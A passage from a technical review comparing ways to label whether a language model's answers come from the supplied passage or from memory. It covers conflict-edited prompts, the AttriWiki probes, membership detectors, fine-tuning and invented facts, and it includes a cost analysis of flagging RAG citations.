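Probes need the same control, because hidden states surely contain information about how familiar a subject is. Brink and colleagues' probe labelled 87.1% of answers "context" when the model knew the fact and the passage also contained it. This is somewhat reassuring, because it means the probe's labels can't depend only on what the model knows. But with both sources available, there is no way to check whether those labels were correct.

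### When a flag is worth showing

A detector can beat chance and still be useless for warning readers. Suppose a RAG system flags citations whose answers seem to come from memory. If the answer did come from memory, the flag avoids the cost of a missed case, which Abbas and colleagues call c. If it came from the passage, the flag costs 1, because someone checks a sound citation for nothing. With precision p, the share of flags that are correct, the average gain per flag is

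p · c − (1 − p) = p(1 + c) − 1

so flags are worth showing only if p is above 1/(1 + c).

If the two errors are equally bad, c is 1 and the precision has to exceed 0.50. The highest precision that Abbas and colleagues found at any flagging level was 0.45, on Qwen2.5-14B, so each flag would lose 0.10 on average. If missing a memory answer is three times as bad as a false flag, the threshold falls to 0.25, and the same flags gain 0.80 each. At a precision of 0.45, flagging breaks even when c is about 1.2, so it could easily be worthwhile in a medical setting, where an unsupported citation could do harm.

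At a cost ratio of 3, the best flagging policy reduced total costs by 32.1% on Qwen2.5-14B, but by only 7.4% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 2.9% on Llama-3.1-8B. It did not reduce them on the other three models.

The main reason is that memory answers are rare. If they make up a share π of all answers, flagging is worthwhile only if the detector's flag rate is at least (1 − π)/(πc) times as high on memory answers as on context answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, where π is 8.2%, this ratio must be at least 11.2 when c is 1 and 3.7 when c is 3. A probe that was right 87% of the time on both classes would reach a ratio of only 6.7, with a precision of 0.37. High accuracy on a balanced test set is therefore weak evidence that a detector is ready to use.

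The precision of 0.45 also depends on the scoring rule. Abbas and colleagues attribute it to one claim in five coming from memory on Qwen2.5-14B, but that proportion holds only if the 140 conflict-flagged answers are excluded. If those answers counted as context and the detector flagged them as often as other context answers, the precision would fall to about 0.33, which is still above the threshold for c = 3. The precision would probably fall further, because when a model's answer disputes a false date, the model has usually memorized the real one, and the detector tends to flag answers about facts the model has memorized.

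A detector can't replace conflict labels for estimating the memory rate either. Abbas and colleagues tried to estimate the rate from the detector's scores alone by assuming the scores were a mixture of two distributions, and the estimates were far too high. Even with 150 labelled examples, the error was 4.2 percentage points, about half the rate they measured for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Testing a detector based on membership

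Conflict labels could also test whether a membership detector gives any information about the source of an answer. The hidden-state classifier of Yu and colleagues is the obvious candidate. Neither they nor Abbas and colleagues have carried out the test proposed below.

The experimenter would take only documents known to be in the training data, edit one value in each, and ask a question about it. The model's answers would provide the source labels. The membership detector would then score the same prompts, and the experimenter would measure how well its scores separate memory answers from context answers. Since every document is a member, a detector that responds only to membership should score about 0.5. Using only members also controls for the age difference between old and new Wikipedia pages, which may explain much of the original result.

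Mixing member and non-member documents would make the test unreliable, because a detector could score above chance by identifying membership alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model answers from memory for 30 of 200 member documents and 6 of 200 non-member documents. A detector that identified membership perfectly and used no other information about the source would reach an AUROC of 0.68, because most memory answers come from member documents.

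The original experiments asked models to continue a passage. The detector also separated members from non-members with question prompts, at AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.97 on six models, so the question format shouldn't be an obstacle. Pythia would be a sensible model to start with because it was trained on the public Pile, so its membership labels would be reliable.

A harder problem is that the edit itself can change the detector's score. A page edited to say that Bergen is the capital of Norway no longer exactly matches the page the model trained on, and Duan and colleagues found that small changes can make membership tests classify a training document as new. One remedy is to edit a single value in a long passage and record the score before and after. A same-length edit that preserves the meaning, such as replacing a name with an alias, would show how much of any change in score comes from altering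 the text at all.

The experimenter could also score the unedited passage and use the label from the edited run. This preserves the membership label but assumes the model used the same source in both runs. I'd report both versions, since they have different weaknesses and agreement between them would be fairly convincing.

Matching examples on closed-book confidence also matters here, because otherwise the detector could separate memory answers from context answers just by identifying well-learned text. Models probably store more facts from documents that appear many times in the training data, and these documents may also shift the hidden states in a distinctive way.

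If the detector fails, the same examples can help to build a better one. Yu and colleagues improved their detector by measuring the shift along the line between the average member and the average non-member, which raised the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.14 on three models. The experimenter could instead use the line between the average memory answer and the average context answer:

v = mean(h_with − h_without | memory) − mean(h_with − h_without | context)

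The angle between this direction and the membership direction would show how similar the two are. If they are nearly perpendicular in the layers where each works best, membership is probably the wrong thing to train a source detector on.

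## Labelling the source without a contradiction

A detector trained on conflict labels learns only from prompts that contradict the model's memory, but users would mostly run it on prompts that don't. Brink and colleagues attribute this problem to the labels. When the answer is Bergen in the passage but Oslo in the model's memory, both sources are available and the model has to resolve the conflict. Brink and colleagues therefore argue that designs like that of Tighidet and colleagues "conflate provenance with conflict resolution".

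This objection goes too far as a criticism of individual labels, since an answer of "Bergen" still came from the prompt. It applies more strongly to detectors, because a probe trained only on contradictory prompts could learn to recognise signs of conflict that ordinary prompts don't contain.

### How AttriWiki leaves the model only one source

Brink and colleagues built AttriWiki, a dataset in which each prompt leaves the model only one place to get the answer. They made it in five steps:

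1. They collect 20,000 Wikipedia passages. GPT-4o-mini picks up to three names from each, leaving out numbers, exact dates and names that closely resemble the page's title.
2. They test whether the model can recall each name without reading it. For King Henry III, one test is a dialogue in which Alice can't remember who was king of England at the Battle of Evesham and Bob is about to tell her. Another is a direct question, and the third is the passage itself, cut off just before the name. If the model gives the name in any of the three, it counts as known.
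3. If the name is known, GPT-4o-mini rewrites the passage without it, so the model has to answer from memory.
4. If the name is unknown, it stays in the passage for the model to read. GPT-4o-mini removes a different name instead, so that signs of rewriting don't give the label away.
5. They add an unfinished sentence, such as "The author of the novel Frankenstein is named", and record the model's hidden states as it completes the sentence.

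This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Here, a name counts as known after a single success, whereas TriState-Bench requires success on all three questions. The looser rule makes sense because the worse mistake is to call a name unknown when the model remembers it, since the answer could then come from either the prompt or memory. Relying on a single closed-book question leads to this mistake fairly often. Across the six models that Abbas and colleagues tested, such a question elicited the original value for only 33% to 84% of the answers that later came from memory.

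When rewriting the text, GPT-4o-mini can also miss a mention of the name or leave enough detail to infer it. The model being tested can then get the answer from its prompt, and that answer will be wrongly labelled "memory". Page titles caused the same kind of error in Abbas and colleagues' first protocol.

### What the probes achieved

The best probe reached a macro-F1 of 0.96 using the hidden states at the last token of the name in the model's answer, where it could also learn which names are famous. A linear probe at the first generated token scored 0.91 to 0.92. That is probably the better figure to remember, although the first token is nearly always the start of the name as well.

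Only part of this score comes from the wording of the passages. Brink and colleagues trained classifiers on the passages alone, without the model's hidden states, and these scored 0.65 to 0.67, well below the probes. Passages with known names used more general words, such as "countries" and "nationalities", while those with unknown names more often contained phrases such as "born in".

Brink and colleagues also tested the linear probe on the ParaRel conflict prompts, which were not in its training data. It scored 0.77 to 0.81, while the probe of Tighidet and colleagues scored 0.64 to 0.76. Brink and colleagues conclude that training without conflicts is sufficient and even preferable.

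The comparison doesn't establish that, because the two probes differ in more than their labels. The AttriWiki probe combines all layers, while the other uses only the best one. The AttriWiki probe also reads the first generated token, when the answer has already begun, while the other reads the last prompt token.

The amount of training data differs even more. The AttriWiki probe trained on roughly 16,000 to 17,000 examples per model, while the published ParaRel groups contain only 668 conflict examples for Llama, 1,036 for Mistral and 4,156 for Qwen. The AttriWiki probe's lead shrinks as the number of conflict examples grows, from 13 points for Llama to 6 for Mistral and 4 for Qwen. This is the pattern we would expect if the ParaRel probe mainly lacked data. Training the same probe on equal numbers of conflict and AttriWiki examples would show whether that explains the gap.

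The AttriWiki probe's lead also depends on the subject. For facts about companies and their products, it scored 0.63 on Qwen, while the conflict-trained probe scored 0.76. Brink and colleagues attribute this gap to AttriWiki having almost no facts about who owns which product.

### A rule that only searches the prompt

In AttriWiki, the label "context" means that the name is in the prompt, and "memory" means that it isn't. A rule that searched the prompt for the model's answer would therefore get nearly every label right without examining the model. It would miss some of the 10% to 12% of completions that give the name in other words. The text-only classifiers don't test this rule, because they were given the passages but not the answers.

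The table compares this rule with the linear probe on each published test. SQuAD pairs questions with passages that contain the answers, and WebQuestions has only questions.

| Test | Intended label | Is the search rule right? | Result for the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttriWiki | both kinds | nearly always | macro-F1 of 0.91 to 0.92 |
| SQuAD, facts the model doesn't know | context | nearly always | 92% to almost 100% correct |
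| WebQuestions | memory | nearly always | 96% to almost 100% correct |
| Known facts with an irrelevant passage | memory | nearly always | 92% labelled memory |
| ParaRel conflict prompts | both kinds | nearly always | macro-F1 of 0.77 to 0.81 |
| Decoys, where an unrelated passage happens to contain the answer | presumably memory | no | 72% correct |

Only the decoys distinguish the probe from the search rule. The linear probe's 72% on them is evidence that it does more than detect repetition, especially since a more complex probe fell to 54% on the same test. But the result comes from one model, and Brink and colleagues didn't check that the decoy passages were irrelevant. The model may also have copied some answers from the decoys, in which case "context" would be the correct label.

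The irrelevant-passage result rules out a cruder rule that labels an answer "context" whenever the prompt contains a passage. The search rule is still consistent with this result, because a random passage rarely contains the answer.

Brink and colleagues also report that the probe's classifications predict errors. When the model knew a fact but received an irrelevant passage, a "context" classification was associated with an increase in errors of up to about 70%. The search rule would predict this too, since a wrong name copied from the passage is in the prompt. Adding many decoys to the training data would be an easy way to make the probe rely less on repetition.

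### When the model has both sources

Even a perfect single-source label doesn't show which source a model uses when the answer is in both its prompt and its memory, and that is the choice that matters in RAG. Single-source labels come from cases where the model has no choice, because the answer is missing from either the prompt or its memory. They don't cover a model that has memorized that Oslo is the capital of Norway and is also given a passage containing that fact.

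Brink and colleagues' probe labelled 87.1% of such answers "context", but nothing verifies those labels. In Abbas and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B followed the edited passage for almost the same share of known values. But the two studies used different questions, and similar totals don't show that the two methods would agree on individual answers.

One could check the probe's original labels by editing the passages in the same cases and seeing how the model's answers change. The labels would be more believable if answers labelled "context" switched to the substitute much more often than the others. This check needs a contradiction, though, and it assumes that the edit doesn't change which source the model uses.

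Brink and colleagues use conflict labels as the correct answers in the ParaRel test, which they use to show that their probe generalises. If those labels confused the source of an answer with the way the model resolved the conflict, a high score would be little reason to trust the probe. The result makes more sense as evidence that the two kinds of label largely agree.

Withholding the passage provides a way to label answers without a contradiction or a probe. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) counts information as influential if the model gives the answer the information points to and would not give that answer without it. By this definition, a passage does not influence an answer the model would also give without it, but Brink and colleagues' probe attributes most such answers to context. The two results could both be right, because the definition identifies answers that depend on the passage,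 while the probe tries to identify the source that produced them.

### Teaching the model the facts

Another way to know what a model has in memory is to train it on chosen texts. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on one collection of cybersecurity texts and held out a second. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. With no passages in the prompt, accuracy on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

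They then built WMDP-Cyber++, a benchmark of 1,987 such questions. Each comes with three passages from the training collection and three from the held-out one. GPT-4o joins the six into a single document and tracks the source of each part. The training passages get the label "in-weight" and the held-out passages get "in-context".

Trinh and colleagues used these labels to test four attribution methods, which score how much each passage contributed to an answer. The researchers added rules to turn those scores into source labels. They assumed that a relevant passage with a low score repeats information already in the model's memory. The best result was 0.52, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

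This is weak evidence that the methods fail to find the source of an answer, because the labels record what the model was exposed to, rather than what it used to answer. They are in effect membership labels, although they are certain for the fine-tuning data.

The test was even harder because Trinh and colleagues scored only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without any passages but the original model did not. The fine-tuned model didn't need either kind of passage, so a method that measures the effect of removing a passage may have had no effect to detect. The test also didn't include a probe like the one trained on AttriWiki.

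It's also not entirely clear what the models learned. One definition in the paper describes the questions and correct answers as drawn from the training set. If the models were trained on these, some of the jump to 96.8% would come from memorising the test answers rather than learning from the texts.

The comparison between the original and fine-tuned models is more useful. Trinh and colleagues ranked the passages for both models with each attribution method, then measured how well the two models' rankings agreed. Agreement was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings, so the scores seem to depend on what the model already knows as well as on the passages. A model fine-tuned on unrelated text would be a useful control, since any fine-tuning might change the rankings somewhat.

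For source labels, fine-tuning is most useful for making two versions of a model, one that has learned a fact and one that hasn't. If the untrained version answers correctly only when it has the passage, its answer came from context. If the trained version answers with no passage, its answer came from memory. Using both versions makes it possible to compare the two sources on the same fact, which AttriWiki can't do because its memory examples use known names and its context examples use unknown ones.

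The test still doesn't show which source the fine-tuned model uses when it also has the passage. A model may also use facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning differently from facts that appeared many times in its original training data. Trinh and colleagues recommend repeating the test with other fine-tuning methods and settings.

### Facts that only the prompt can supply

An invented fact can't be in the model's memory. If a passage says that the capital of the made-up country Zorvania is Melvik, and the model answers "Melvik", it must have taken the name from the passage.

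Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Encode Once, Answer Many*, used such facts to test a system that converts a document into LoRA weights, so that a model can answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt. Their results for the unmodified model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, also show how well invented facts work as source labels:

| Probe | Correct with no passage | Correct with the passage |
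|---|---|---|
| Passages about invented people, organisations and places | 1.3% | 91.4% |
| Real passages with one fact changed to a made-up value | 0.4% | 93.8% |
| Passages that contradict a well-known fact | 0.0% | 84.7% |

An answer counts as "correct" here if it agrees with the passage. The model scored near zero without a passage, so it could hardly ever guess the invented values, and nearly all the correct answers in the first two rows came from the prompt.

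For the second row, Zhong and colleagues made two copies of each passage with different made-up values and asked the same question about both. The model gave the right value for both copies 88.6% of the time. The model may remember the real value that a made-up one replaced, so these passages can still contradict its memory, and only the first row avoids memory completely.

In the third row, the model followed the passage 84.7% of the time and gave the well-known fact 11.9% of the time, a memorization ratio of 12.3%. It followed the passage 7 to 9 points less often than in the other two probes. The comparison is rough because the passages differ, but it suggests a baseline error rate. If a model misses about 9% of answers even when it has nothing to remember, an experimenter shouldn't attribute every failure to follow a contradictory passage to memory.

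Invented facts can also separate conflict resolution from memory, a separation Brink and colleagues find missing in conflict designs. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) started with 373 entities from NeoQA, a set of made-up people, places, products and events. They changed one attribute at a time, such as a birth date or a headquarters, to make 7,440 pairs of contradictory descriptions. One of them checked every altered value, and they removed any names that had an English Wikipedia article.

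Both descriptions appear in the prompt, so the model's choice shows which passage it favours rather than whether it prefers context to memory. Most of the 13 models favoured descriptions attributed to governments and newspapers over those attributed to individuals. Putting Bergen in a government document could therefore produce a lower memory rate than putting it in a social media post. An experimenter could first measure this preference on invented facts, then keep the attribution fixed when testing real ones.

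Invented facts can't be used to measure how often a model answers from memory, because it has no memory of them. They are useful for measuring a detector's false alarms, since "memory" is always the wrong verdict when the model correctly reports an invented fact. The closed-book check is still necessary because a model has a fair chance of guessing some invented values, such as a fictional person's marital status.

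Published collections make this easier. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier provide 3,537 fabricated Wikipedia-style articles, along with paraphrases and versions that stay on topic but leave out the answer. They designed these for tracing answers back to documents, but the versions without answers would also work as the unrelated-passage control. Later models may be trained on any published collection, so its facts may not be new to them.

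Newly invented facts and fine-tuning would work well together. The experimenter would fine-tune one copy of the model on half of the facts and put the other half in its prompts, then swap the halves for a second copy. Every fact would supply one memory example and one context example, so a detector couldn't succeed by recognising famous subjects. Decoys would still be necessary to stop the detector from just searching the prompt.

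### Choosing a design

| Design | What the label establishes | Facts it covers | Main cost | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | The document was, or probably was, in the training data | Any fact, but only through the documents that state it | Low if the training data is public; otherwise the labels are doubtful | For privacy and copyright questions, or to study how exposure affects recall |
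| Conflict | The disputed value in the edited run came from the passage or from memory | Facts the model answers consistently without a passage, including false beliefs | A closed-book run and an edited run for each fact, plus careful checks of the edits | To measure how often a model answers from memory against its passages, or to test a detector |
| Single-source | Only one source could have supplied the answer, if the recall tests and deletions worked | Known names for memory and unknown names for context | For AttriWiki, $2.33 in fees to add one model and up to about 10 GPU-hours; more for a new collection of texts | To train a detector on many examples, before testing it on decoys and conflicts |
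| Fine-tuning | The model did or did not see the document during fine-tuning | Facts that the fine-tuned model can answer and the original can't | A training run for each model, with access to its weights | To compare the same model before and after it learns a fact |
| Invented facts | A correct answer came from the prompt | Made-up facts that the model can't guess | Writing and checking new facts, and replacing them once they may be in training data | To measure reading errors and a detector's false alarms, or to study conflicts between passages |
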